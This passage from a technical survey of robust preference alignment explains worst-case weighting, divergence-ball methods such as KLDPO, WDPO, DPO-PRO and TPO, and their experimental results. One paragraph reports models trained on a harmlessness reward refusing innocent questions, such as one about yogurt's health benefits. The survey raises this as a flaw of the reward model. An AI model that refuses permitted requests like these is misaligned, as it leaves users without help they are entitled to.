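Algorithms for this problem often converge to weights well inside the simplex. This is consistent with the corner argument, which concerns the worst-served user of a fixed policy. The algorithms search for weights under which the max-min policy also has the highest weighted average reward, as group methods do when they reweight groups.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, use this fact to avoid a new round of reinforcement learning. The objective is linear in the weights and concave in the policy, so a minimax theorem lets them swap the order of the two optimisations and look for the weights first. For any fixed weights, the best KL-penalised policy has a known form, which leads to

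$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \prod_{i=1}^{d}\pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i^*},$$

where $\pi_i$ is a specialist policy trained on reward $i$ alone. The weights $w^*$ minimise the average, over prompts, of the logarithm of the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The developer trains $d$ specialists in the ordinary way and then searches over only $d$ numbers.

The product can favour a response that no specialist is likely to choose. If the three responses in the example have equal reference probabilities and $\beta$ is 0.1, each specialist chooses the medium response about 0.03% of the time, but the combined policy with equal weights chooses it 79% of the time. The detailed response has a low probability in the product because the brevity specialist gives it a probability of about two in a billion. Wang and colleagues report that their method did at least as well as MaxMin-RLHF with much less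 computation.

The weights can also change while the model is writing. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, leave the reference model untouched and build each response in blocks of, typically, 16 tokens (words or parts of words):

1. Sample 16 candidate blocks from the reference model.
2. Use one value function per quality to predict the final reward if the reference model continued from each candidate.
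3. Start from equal weights and repeatedly shift weight towards the qualities with low predicted values.
4. Append the candidate with the highest weighted value, and start again.

Son and colleagues require balance among the rewards as each response develops, which is stricter than what Wang and colleagues require. Wang and colleagues average each reward over prompts before taking the worst case, so a policy could neglect brevity on some prompts and make up for it on others. Son and colleagues' worst case corresponds to a user whose priorities change every few words to whatever the model is currently neglecting, and no real user behaves like that.

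Son and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, using helpfulness and harmlessness as the two qualities. GPT-4o scored both, and a response won if the lower of its two scores was higher than the lower of the two scores for the reference model's response. The robust method won 59.1% of the time, and the same decoding procedure with equal weights won 57.6%. If GPT-4o judged all 1,024 test prompts, the standard error of each figure is about 1.5 points, as large as the gap between them. The benefit was clearer with five qualities scored by reward models, where decoding with equal weights sacrificed safety to improve the others and the robust method did not. Finding the weights added less than 4.5% to decoding time, although generating 16 candidates made both procedures about ten times slower than sampling one response. Son and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the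 robust outputs, and the fine-tuned model avoided that slowdown and still won 57.9% of the time.

### Restricting the weights

A developer who thinks the corners are unrealistic can remove them. If the weight on detail is known to be at least 0.6, the detailed response is worth at least 1.2 to every remaining user. It ties with the medium response for a user at that minimum and is better for everyone else. If the minimum is 0.7, the detailed response has a worst-case value of 1.4 and is the only max-min choice.

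With more than two rewards, upper and lower limits on the weights define a polytope, a region with flat sides, and the worst case moves to one of its corners. If everyone gives safety at least half the weight, the three imaginary users become one who cares only about safety, one who splits the weight equally between safety and helpfulness, and one who splits it equally between safety and brevity.

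Another option is to start from a stated preference $w_0$ and include every weighting within a distance $\rho$ of it. As long as this neighbourhood stays inside the simplex, the worst-case value is

$$w_0\cdot V(\pi)\;-\;\rho\,\big\lVert V(\pi)-\bar V(\pi)\mathbf{1}\big\rVert,$$

where $V(\pi)$ lists the $d$ values, $\bar V(\pi)$ is their mean and $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. Robustness here amounts to a penalty on uneven values, and $\rho$ sets its size. A cone, which contains all directions within some angle of the stated one, has a similar effect. With two rewards, both shapes reduce to an interval.

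Once the set is restricted, maximizing worst-case value and minimizing worst-case regret can lead to different policies. If the weight on detail can be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, the medium response still has the best worst-case value, 1.2, but a user who cares only about detail regrets it by 0.8. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret gives the detailed response 80% of the time and the medium one 20% of the time, and no user regrets it by more than 0.16. A developer who knows that the weight is at least 0.6 can avoid regret without knowing its exact value, because the detailed response is best for every such user. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) makes the same distinction in general terms, between recovering users' hidden rewards and choosing a policy with low regret.

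*MATO* (2026) centres the range of allowed weights on initial weights stated by the user. During decoding, it increases the weight on neglected qualities, and a parameter $\tau$ controls how far the weights may move from the user's own. The user's stated weights are evidence about where the centre should be, but not about the right value of $\tau$.

Safety requirements more naturally come from the developer or a regulator, who may find it easier to specify a required level of safety than a weight. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) treats some qualities as constraints and applies the user's weights only to the rest. A constraint still implies a weight. If the developer in the example maximises the detail reward while requiring an average brevity reward of at least 1, the resulting policy gives the medium response five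 times in six and the detailed one otherwise. This mix is optimal only for weights of 0.6 on detail and 0.4 on brevity, which the developer never had to choose.

### One blended user or a mixed population

Weights of 0.8 on detail and 0.2 on brevity can describe one person who values both, or a population in which 80% of people care only about detail and 20% only about brevity. Every policy that ignores $w$ has the same value in both cases. For instance, the detailed response is worth 1.6 to the one person and an average of 1.6 across the population.

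The blended user and the population produce different comparisons because choice probabilities aren't linear in rewards. The blended user gives the detailed response a reward of 1.6 and the brief one 0.4, and so prefers detailed with probability $\sigma(1.2)=0.77$. In the population the probability is $0.8\,\sigma(2)+0.2\,\sigma(-2)=0.73$. The other pairs barely distinguish the two. Detailed beats medium 60% of the time in both cases, and medium beats brief 69% of the time for the blended user and 68% in the population.

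Asking the same person twice helps much more. If people choose between detailed and brief twice, and each choice is drawn independently from that person's probabilities, blended users repeat their answer 64% of the time and members of the mixed population 79% of the time.

The two readings also imply different regret for the detailed response. Blended users have none, since it is their favourite, but each brevity user in the population has a regret of 2. A developer who treats the population's weights as one person's priorities would overlook this conflict between users, and would also miss that personalisation could raise the population's average from 1.6 to 2.

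### Policies that receive the weights

If the policy receives $w$ with the prompt, it can respond differently to each user. The values $V_i$ then change with $w$, so their weighted sum isn't linear in $w$ and the corner argument no longer holds. In the example, the ideal policy gives the detailed response when the weight on detail is above 0.6, the brief one when it is below 0.4, and the medium one in between. The worst-served users are now those who get the medium response, with a value of 1.2, while users at the corners get 2.

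*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves that, if the KL penalty is small enough, a policy trained on one weighting is strictly worse for users with a different favourite response than a system that selects responses using each user's own weights. Serving every weighting need not take much more data. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) studies a learner that collects data from a simulator in a single phase and must then produce a near-optimal policy for any weighting of $m$ known rewards. The number of queries it needs grows no faster than the logarithm of $m$, because similar weightings have similar optimal values and can share data. The bound also grows with the number of states, which for a language model would include every possible partial text, so it gives little guidance on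 how much data training one would take.

A single language model usually learns some weightings better than others, and the developer must decide which ones to practise. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, let an adversary decide. Each prompt begins with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and the training objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{c}\ \mathbb{E}_{w\sim \mathrm{Dir}(c)}\big[V_w(\pi(\cdot\mid\cdot,w))\big].$$

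$\mathrm{Dir}(c)$ is a Dirichlet distribution over the simplex, with one positive parameter for each reward. If all the parameters equal 1, every weighting is equally likely. Larger equal parameters make weightings near the centre more likely, and smaller ones make weightings near the edges more likely. Training starts from the uniform distribution. In each round, the algorithm draws eight weightings, scores the model's responses under them and adjusts $c$ to make low-scoring weightings more likely. It then draws 64 prompts with weightings from the new distribution and updates the policy on the weighted reward.

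An unrestricted adversary would put all its probability on the single worst weighting, which can change abruptly from one round to the next. Lee and colleagues cap the Dirichlet parameters so that the distribution always has some spread. As a result, the objective protects a neighbourhood of weightings on average rather than exactly the worst one. The Dirichlet family also limits the distribution's shape, so with two rewards it can't concentrate on two separate interior weightings where the policy does badly.

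The adversary favours weightings with low value, but value can be low even when the policy is well trained. If the policy in the example were already ideal, the adversary would still concentrate on weights between 0.4 and 0.6, where the two rewards conflict and no policy can achieve more than 1.2. Lee and colleagues found much lower values near the centre than at the corners. An adversary based on regret would not focus on conflicts that no policy can resolve, but it would need the best achievable value for each weighting, and estimating those values is the computationally demanding step that a single conditioned model avoids. In practice, the adversary's score compares each reward with others in the same batch, which partly removes differences in level, and Lee and colleagues describe the result as a heuristic for their stated objective.

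They trained Llama-2-7B, an older open model, and tested it with 11 weightings of each pair of qualities. The table gives the weighted reward for the worst of the 11 weightings, averaged over five training runs.

| Method | Harmless and helpful | Humorous and helpful | Good and faithful summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One model, adversarial weights | 0.760 | 1.084 | −0.282 |
| One model, fixed distribution of weights (Panacea) | 0.315 | 0.196 | −0.618 |
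| One model, target rewards in the prompt (Rewards-in-Context) | 0.024 | −0.049 | −0.244 |
| Specialists merged by weight (Rewarded Soups) | 0.293 | 0.349 | −0.274 |
| Specialists trained on skewed mixtures, then merged (Bone Soups) | 0.407 | 0.665 | −0.184 |

The adversarial method has a large lead on the first two pairs but none on summaries, where the two reward models score responses almost independently and rarely conflict. It took 8.95 GPU hours on the harmless and helpful pair, compared with 101.94 for training a separate model for each of the 11 weightings.

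These methods differ in much more than how they choose weights, so you can't tell from the table how much the adversary contributed. A better test replaced the adversary with one of three fixed Dirichlet distributions and kept everything else the same. The adversary's advantage over the best fixed distribution was modest on the harmless and helpful pair and much larger on humour and helpfulness. The distribution that favoured the centre was the best fixed one on one pair and the worst on the other, which supports the claim that a developer can't easily pick a good distribution in advance.

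### Borrowing from neighbouring preferences

A model may still be poorly trained for some weightings, and a user may ask for one of them. In *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2025) propose Robust Preference Selection, a remedy that needs no retraining. They describe a user by a direction in a plane whose axes are helpfulness and verbosity. Their method picks five directions within 30° of the user's, generates one response for each, scores the responses by the user's own direction and returns the best.

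Robust Preference Selection uses the neighbours to generate candidates but scores them only by the stated preference, so despite its name it isn't a worst-case method. In the running example, a user might state a weight of 0.7 on detail, with a neighbourhood from 0.5 to 0.9. The neighbour at 0.5 contributes the medium response and the neighbour at 0.9 the detailed one. At the stated weight these are worth 1.2 and 1.4, so the method returns the detailed response. A max-min method would choose the medium response, because the true weight might be 0.5, where the detailed response is worth only 1.

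The comparison in the experiments is fair on cost, since the baseline also generates five responses, all from the stated direction, and picks the best by the same score. Mao and colleagues tested three models with seven billion parameters on three datasets. Under GPT-4o-mini as judge, their method won more than half of the comparisons in all nine combinations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a second judge on all three datasets, also favoured it on average in every combination. Human raters compared responses on one dataset, HelpSteer2. The win rates on that dataset, in per cent, for preferences at 20° and 45° from pure helpfulness were:

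| Training of the model | GPT-4o-mini, 20° | GPT-4o-mini, 45° | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 20° | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 45° | People, 20° | People, 45° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On weighted preferences | 57.8 | 68.8 | 53.0 | 60.9 | 50.6 | 72.1 |
| DPO | 53.6 | 54.5 | 51.6 | 51.5 | 52.9 | 50.4 |
| Instruction tuning only | 58.9 | 94.3 | 53.4 | 83.5 | 55.6 | 85.5 |

The human raters confirm a large gain at 45° for two of the models and almost none for the DPO model. The reason for the gain is less clear. Mao and colleagues assume that neighbouring directions lie closer to the model's training data and so yield better responses, but the largest gain came from the model with no training on weighted preferences. Another possible explanation is that five different instructions produce more varied candidates than five attempts at the same one.

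Their theorem, that the best of the neighbours' responses has at least as high an expected score, also assumes that scores barely change between neighbouring directions. They checked this for turns of 5° and 10°, where the correlations between scores were at least 0.93. At 30°, their bound allows a score to change by about half of the largest possible score. The neighbourhood also covers a wide range of weights. For a user who weights the two qualities equally, it extends from 21% to 79% on helpfulness.

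### Users outside the list

Even the full simplex includes only users whose reward is a weighted average of the listed ones. Suppose some users in the example care about humour, and that the detailed and brief responses each score 2 for it while the medium response scores 0. A developer who lists only detail and brevity will choose the medium response and report a worst-case value of 1.2, but users who want humour will get a reward of 0. If the developer adds humour to the list, the max-min policy gives the medium response 45% of the time and each of the others 27%, and each of the three rewards averages 1.09.

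The reported guarantee fell because the list became more complete. Adding a reward can never raise the worst case, so a developer can't compare lists by their worst-case values. For the same reason, some of the decline that Son and colleagues saw in both robust and equal-weight decoding as they increased the number of values to ten would have occurred with any method.

Non-negative weights exclude anyone who dislikes a listed quality. If friendliness is on the list, no weighting in the simplex represents a user who prefers unfriendly answers. One of the simulated groups in the MaxMin-RLHF experiments had this preference. The developer can include such users by adding the negative of the friendliness reward to the list.

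A weighted average also leaves out people who want several qualities in the same answer. Tossing a coin between the detailed and brief responses gives an average of 1 on both rewards, but each answer scores 0 on one of them. *Projection Optimization* (2025) covers such users with a weighted $p$-norm, $\big(\sum_i w_i r_i^p\big)^{1/p}$, which equals the weighted average when $p=1$ and approaches the lowest reward as $p$ falls towards minus infinity. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in the example, the medium response scores higher than the detailed one when $p$ is below about 0.44. If the medium response scored 0.9 on both rewards, no linear weighting would select it, even though someone who wanted balance in every answer would. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) identifies the same limitation of fixed linear weights, and changes the weights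 during training to reach compromises that fixed weights miss.

A listed reward may also fail to measure the quality it is named after. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training scored these refusals highly, while a different harmlessness model penalised them. If the set of users includes one who puts all the weight on such a harmlessness reward, a robust method will protect someone who wants needless refusals.

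Developers sometimes drop qualities they could have included. The reward model in the Robust Preference Selection experiments rates six attributes, among them correctness and honesty, but the method selects responses by helpfulness and verbosity alone. The instructions to the GPT-4o-mini judge did mention correctness and required it to reject false or unsafe answers whatever the user's weights.

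## Divergence balls around the preference data

A developer may have no group labels and no list of qualities, only pooled comparisons and a suspicion that future users will differ from the annotators. A divergence ball turns this suspicion into an uncertainty set. Its centre is the nominal distribution $P_0$, which produced the comparisons, and its radius $\rho$ limits how far the future distribution may lie from it:

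$$\mathcal{P}(\rho)=\{P : D(P,P_0)\le\rho\}.$$

Here $D$ measures the distance between two distributions. Robust training minimises the expected DPO loss under the worst distribution in the ball. Researchers often picture an adversary who sees the policy and picks the distribution that the policy predicts worst. The choice of $D$ determines which distributions the adversary can pick. Xu and colleagues develop KLDPO for the KL divergence and WDPO for the Wasserstein distance.

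### Reweighting the comparisons

In practice the centre of the ball is the dataset itself, with probability $1/n$ on each of its $n$ comparisons. The KL adversary chooses new probabilities $p_i$ to solve

$$\max_{p}\ \sum_i p_i\,\ell_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_i\ln(n p_i)\le\rho,\qquad \sum_i p_i=1,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the policy's loss on comparison $i$. To find the solution, attach a multiplier $\tau$ to the first constraint and $\mu$ to the second, and set the derivative with respect to each $p_i$ to zero. This gives $\ell_i-\tau(\ln(np_i)+1)-\mu=0$, and so

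$$p_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}}.$$

The worst-case distribution weights each comparison in proportion to $\exp(\text{loss}/\tau)$. A small radius corresponds to a large $\tau$ and nearly equal weights. As the radius grows, $\tau$ falls and the weight concentrates on the comparisons that the policy predicts worst.

KLDPO repeats three steps:

1. Compute the DPO loss on each comparison.
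2. Weight each comparison in proportion to $\exp((\ell_i-\bar\ell)/\tau)$, where $\bar\ell$ is the average loss.
3. Move the policy's parameters down the gradient of the weighted loss.

Subtracting $\bar\ell$ doesn't change the weights once they are normalized to sum to one. A more important departure from the theory is that the developer sets $\tau$ rather than the radius $\rho$, so the radius changes during training. If the losses become more similar, so do the weights, and the implied ball shrinks.

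Suppose the policy's implicit rewards match those fitted to the pooled data in the running example, where the detailed response leads the brief one by 1.04. The loss is 0.30 on a comparison the detailed response won and 1.34 on one the brief response won. With $\tau=1$, each win for the brief response counts 2.8 times as much as each win for the detailed one. This raises the brief response's share of wins in comparisons between the two from 27% to 51%, a KL divergence of 0.13.

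### Moving the comparisons

A Wasserstein adversary can alter the comparisons themselves. The Wasserstein distance is the least cost of turning one distribution into another, where moving probability costs more the further it has to go. WDPO uses the version that squares the distance moved. If the adversary shifts each comparison $z_i$ by a small amount $\delta_i$, the loss on it rises by about $\nabla_z\ell(z_i;\pi)\cdot\delta_i$, and the ball requires the average of $\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2$ to be at most $\rho^2$. The best use of this budget is to shift every comparison along its own gradient, and further where the gradient is steeper. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the worst-case loss is then approximately

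$$\frac1n\sum_i \ell(z_i;\pi)\;+\;\rho\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\big\lVert\nabla_z\ell(z_i;\pi)\big\rVert^2}.$$

WDPO minimises this expression. In each step it computes the ordinary DPO loss, adds the penalty multiplied by a coefficient tuned by the developer, and updates the policy. Each update requires differentiating twice because the penalty is a gradient. Xu and colleagues therefore ran only KLDPO on their largest model.

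The approximation comes from Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2022) and applies when the radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. A shrinking radius suits sampling error, which also shrinks as data accumulate. But an under-represented group of users stays the same distance from the centre however many comparisons the developer collects.

The method also requires small steps from one comparison to another, so text must first be converted to numbers, such as the vectors a language model uses to represent words. If preference labels can take any value between 0 and 1, the loss changes with the label at a rate equal to the policy's implicit reward gap, so the penalty discourages large gaps. If labels must be exactly 0 or 1, a small step can't change them, and the penalty covers changes in wording but not in which response users prefer.

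Xu and colleagues also bound how quickly both methods learn, for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features apart from a normalising constant. The bound on the error in the estimated parameters shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for DPO. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data for the robust methods and four times as much for DPO. The proof shows that the robust loss on the dataset is within about $n^{-1/2}$ of its true value, then uses this to bound the squared parameter error. These are upper bounds, and Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis would close the gap.

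### The pull towards the reference policy

A single pair of responses is enough to show how the robust loss changes a policy. Suppose the first response wins a share $q$ of its comparisons. DPO sets the implicit reward gap to $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. If KLDPO treats its weights as fixed within each gradient step, it settles at

$$\frac{\tau}{1+\tau}\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

DPO gives a gap of 0.99 between the detailed and brief responses. KLDPO gives 0.49 when $\tau=1$ and 0.09 when $\tau=0.1$. The ranking doesn't change, and the policy stays closer to the reference policy.

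With a fixed radius, robust training may not move the policy away from the reference policy at all. If the data are unlimited and cover all three responses, with each pair compared equally often, a ball with a KL radius of about 0.067 or more contains a distribution for which equal rewards are the best fit. Every policy then has a worst-case loss of at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The reference policy has exactly that loss on every comparison, so robust training leaves it unchanged.

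This differs from choosing a compromise. If the reference policy gives the three responses equal probability, each type of user gets 1.07 on average. If it nearly always writes the detailed response, brevity users still get almost nothing. The max-min policy over the two types' values gives the medium response under either reference policy. Even the worst-group DPO loss, which Group Robust Preference Optimization uses, would give the medium response an implicit lead of 0.16 if the policy couldn't see group labels.

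### Tests with shifted preferences

Xu and colleagues first tested their methods on GPT-2 and a dataset of short texts labelled by emotion. They trained a classifier to score texts for five emotions, and used a blend of its scores for anger and fear as the true reward. They generated the training labels from a blend with a weight of 0.1 on anger, then varied that weight from 0 to 1 in the evaluation. DPO did best near the training blend and got much worse as the weight on anger rose. Both robust methods were steadier and beat DPO under the larger shifts. The same held when the blend multiplied the scores instead of averaging them.

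The shift here is a change in preferences, which is the kind of shift the theory addresses. But a policy that had learned less about fear would also lose less when anger became more important. The comparison doesn't include an untrained reference policy, so it can't rule this out.

The second test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, and ArmoRM, a reward model that scores responses on 19 qualities. Xu and colleagues trained on equal blends of two qualities, such as truthfulness and complexity, and evaluated on five measures, some of which weren't used in training. With each of three training blends, both robust methods beat DPO on all five measures. The gains extended to qualities in the training blend, so at least some of the gain isn't protection against a shift.

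For the third test, the researchers generated ten responses to each prompt and trained on the pair with the highest and lowest overall ArmoRM scores. They evaluated the models on a public leaderboard of tasks with checkable answers. Some of the results, in per cent, were:

| Model | Training | Following instructions | Mathematics | Multistep reasoning | Broad knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
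| Llama 1B | DPO, stopped early | 48 | 8 | 35 | 17 |
| Llama 1B | KLDPO, $\tau=0.05$ | 56 | 8 | 32 | 18 |
| Llama 1B | WDPO | 52 | 9 | 34 | 19 |
| Llama 3B | DPO | 55 | 8 | 36 | 30 |
| Llama 3B | KLDPO, $\tau=0.005$ | 74 | 19 | 35 | 32 |
| Llama 3B | WDPO | 62 | 6 | 36 | 30 |
| Llama 8B | DPO | 62 | 3 | 44 | 33 |
| Llama 8B | KLDPO, $\tau=0.01$ | 75 | 22 | 36 | 37 |

These tasks test whether preference training damages a model's abilities, but not how the model treats people who disagree, because a mathematics problem has the same answer for everyone.

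The DPO baseline also looks weak. The 8B model solves 3% of the mathematics problems, while a 1B model solves 8%, so the 8B model probably lost abilities in training. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, trained the same 8B model with ordinary DPO for one epoch, again on labels from ArmoRM, and report 19.5% on mathematics and 75.4% on following instructions, close to KLDPO's scores. The two studies used different training data, but the comparison suggests that much of KLDPO's lead came from avoiding damage that a gentler DPO run would also have avoided.

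### What the adversary may change

In both of Xu and colleagues' balls, prompts, responses and labels can all shift together. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, object that this lets the adversary put weight on prompts and responses that rarely occur, so the policy gives up performance on common ones to guard against them. They argue that the developer controls which prompts and responses enter the dataset, whereas people's judgements stay uncertain however much data there is. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) makes the same argument and adds that public health goals are often ambiguous.

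Their method, DPO-PRO, therefore moves only the probability that one response beats the other. If $q$ is the estimated probability for a pair, the adversary may choose any $p$ with

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\le\rho.$$

The left side is the chi-squared divergence between the two probabilities. The worst-case probability is $q+\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ or $q-\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$, whichever goes against the policy's current ranking, and it is cut off at 0 or 1. Substituting it into the loss gives ordinary DPO plus a penalty on the size of the policy's reward gap. The penalty is strongest for evenly split pairs, at least when the radius is small, and vanishes for unanimous ones.

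With $\rho=0.1$, the largest value Kim and colleagues tested, the adversary in the running example can move detailed's 60% win rate against medium anywhere between 44% and 75%. The loss is then lowest when detailed and medium have equal rewards, 0.23 above brief. DPO-PRO would therefore drop the majority's slight preference for detailed over medium but keep some of its stronger preference for either over brief.

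DPO-PRO needs $q$ to lie strictly between 0 and 1, which requires several votes on the same pair or a model that outputs probabilities. Most human datasets have one vote per pair, so $q$ is 0 or 1, the adversary can't change it, and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. A developer can get around this by treating each vote as, say, 95% certain, but the uncertainty then comes from the developer, not the annotators.

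Ahmed and colleagues also move only preference probabilities in Robust Nash Alignment, but with one budget for all pairs:

$$\sum_{i<j}\Big[p_{ij}\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{p^*_{ij}}+(1-p_{ij})\ln\frac{1-p_{ij}}{1-p^*_{ij}}\Big]\le\rho,$$

where $p^*_{ij}$ is the estimated probability that response $i$ beats response $j$. The adversary can spend the whole budget on the closest contests. In the example, a budget of 0.02 is enough to make detailed and medium tie, while making all three pairs tie would take 0.20. The policy maximises its worst-case chance of beating a competing policy, so narrow wins in the data don't protect it. Finding the exact worst case is computationally hard, and Ahmed and colleagues instead optimise an approximation that never overstates the worst-case value of their slightly restricted problem. On a summarisation task, language models acting as judges preferred its output to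 that of the non-robust method in five of six configurations.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (Ahmed, Wang and Wang, 2026) instead varies the estimated reward, allowing each response's reward to fall by a margin that is larger for responses with few or poorly connected comparisons. The robust policy then avoids responses about which little is known. These margins shrink as comparisons accumulate. Like the spread among several reward models trained on the same task, they therefore measure uncertainty about one reward, not disagreement between users.

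In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) address changes in what people ask, which Kim and colleagues set aside. They measure distance by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. With a radius of 0.2, the adversary can move 20% of the probability. Within a training batch, the worst case moves that weight from the comparisons with the lowest losses to the one with the highest.

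Mandal and colleagues apply the idea to reward models, to reinforcement learning and to DPO. They trained Gemma-2B on one large collection of preference data and tested how accurately the results ranked responses in other datasets. The scores at different radii, in per cent, were:

| Radius | Reward model, RewardBench | DPO, test set from the training collection | DPO, HHH Alignment | DPO, MT Bench |
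| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 72.3 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 0.8 | 54.1 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

The robust reward model gains almost nothing at small radii, and its performance collapses at large ones. Robust DPO, by contrast, improves even on data from its own training collection. Standard training should do best on that data if it has run to completion, so the improvement may come from concentrating on difficult examples rather than from protection against distribution shift.

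Jian and Yang's TPO uses a separate ball for each kind of shift. The outer ball contains sets of group shares within a total variation distance of the training shares. Inside each group, one Wasserstein ball lets the vectors that represent prompts move, and another lets the adversary flip a fraction $\rho^S$ of the labels. The label ball adds $\rho^S$ times the policy's reward gap to the loss whenever the policy agrees with the label. For a single vote, this loss is lowest at a gap of $\ln\frac{1-\rho^S}{\rho^S}$, which is 2.9 when $\rho^S$ is 0.05, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

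Of these sets, TPO's outer ball comes closest to a set of possible populations, provided that its groups are groups of people. In Jian and Yang's experiments on the emotion data, the six groups were clusters of similar prompts and responses. When they changed the clusters' shares, Qwen2.5-0.5B, another small open model, had a worst-group accuracy of 76.2% with DPO, 78.9% with WDPO and 81.7% with TPO. Accuracy was 76.8% with the group ball alone and 80.4% with the prompt ball alone. Most of the protection against a shift in group shares therefore came from the prompt ball, which does not model those shares. On Llama-3.2-1B, WDPO had a lower worst-group accuracy than DPO under three of the four shifts.

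### How large a group fits inside a ball

A radius of 0.5 means little to a developer who thinks in terms of people, but there is a simple conversion. Suppose a hidden group supplies a share $\alpha$ of the data. If $P_g$ is the distribution of its comparisons and $P_r$ that of everyone else's, the pooled distribution is $P_0=\alpha P_g+(1-\alpha)P_r$. No comparison can then be more than $1/\alpha$ times as common in the group's data as in the pool. Each distance follows:

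- The KL divergence is the group's average value of $\ln(P_g/P_0)$, so it is at most $\ln(1/\alpha)$.
- The chi-squared divergence is the group's average value of $P_g/P_0$, minus 1, so it is at most $1/\alpha-1$.
- The total variation distance is $1-\alpha$ times the distance between the group and everyone else, so it is at most $1-\alpha$.

For a group that supplies 20% of the data, these limits are 1.61, 4 and 0.8. A ball with one of these radii contains the data distribution of every group at least that large, and the developer doesn't need to know who the groups are.

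Divergence balls were used in robust learning before language model alignment. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, used a chi-squared ball to limit the loss of any group above a minimum size. They worried that a poorly served minority would stop using a product, supply less data and then be served even worse. Duchi and Namkoong (2021), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, developed the theory for a family of related divergences. They proved that robustness unavoidably slows learning in some problems, which makes the slower rate for KLDPO and WDPO less surprising.

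In the running example, the conversion gives different answers for a ball over the shares of the two user types and a ball over comparisons. The first ball is centred on 80% users who prefer detail and 20% who prefer brevity. The detailed response needs a weight of at least 0.6 on detail to match the medium one, so it is best until the ball includes populations with more than 40% brevity users. The first row of the table gives the radius at which this happens, and the second gives the radius at which the ball includes a population made up entirely of brevity users. The other two rows are for the ball over comparisons, with unlimited data and all pairs compared equally often.

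| What the ball has to reach | KL | Chi-squared | Total variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type shares: 40% brevity users | 0.105 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Type shares: brevity users only | 1.61 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Comparisons: data for which equal rewards fit best | 0.067 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Comparisons: the brevity users' own data | 0.46 | 1.02 | 0.45 |

The distance between brevity users' comparisons and the pool is far below the general limits, because detail users sometimes make the same choices. But it is still several times the distance at which robust DPO stops changing the reference policy. In this example, any ball over comparisons that is large enough to include the brevity users' data therefore leaves the reference policy unchanged. A real dataset would also contain prompts on which the two types agree, and a policy could still learn from those.

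Mandal and colleagues' results suggest that the same difficulty arises in practice. Guaranteeing protection for any group that supplies 20% of the data requires a total variation radius of 0.8, and at that radius their reward model's score fell from 72.3 to 54.1. At the same radius, their robust DPO beat standard DPO on all three test sets, so the effect on performance depends on the method as well as the radius.

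### Whether the worst case describes anyone

The main objection to these balls is that the adversary reweights comparisons rather than people. A comparison that the policy predicts badly may come from a neglected minority or be a mistake. In the example, 35% of brief's wins over detailed come from detail users who happened to choose against their type. When KLDPO with $\tau=1$ raises brief's wins to 51% of the comparisons, the reweighted data has the win rate expected from a population with 52% brevity users, but only 35% of its comparisons come from brevity users.

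The worst case may not correspond to any population either. Equal rewards best fit data from a user who doesn't care which response appears. No mixture of detail and brevity users would produce such data, because even a population split evenly between them would choose medium over each of the other responses 54% of the time.

Because mistaken labels are common, another robust method uses the same exponential weights in reverse. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proposes Dr. DPO, which weights each comparison in proportion to $e^{-\ell_i/\tau}$ and so discounts those that the policy predicts badly. In the example, with $\tau=1$, this cuts the brevity users' share of the comparisons between detailed and brief from 20% to 10%, whereas KLDPO raises it to 35%. A single surprising vote could be a mistake or a minority opinion, and neither method can distinguish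 the two, so each relies on an assumption about which it is.

Kim and colleagues compared DPO-PRO with DPO and Dr. DPO by flipping preferences in the training data. They trained a small model, Phi-3-mini, on a dataset called UltraFeedback, with preference probabilities from a reward model, and measured how often the trained model's response scored higher than the dataset's preferred one. The win rates, in per cent, were:

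| Method | No flips | 30% flipped | 60% flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 29.80 | 28.23 | 21.77 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.40 | 29.14 | 21.36 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.008$ | 32.56 | 27.76 | 22.02 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ | 27.20 | 27.04 | 24.06 |

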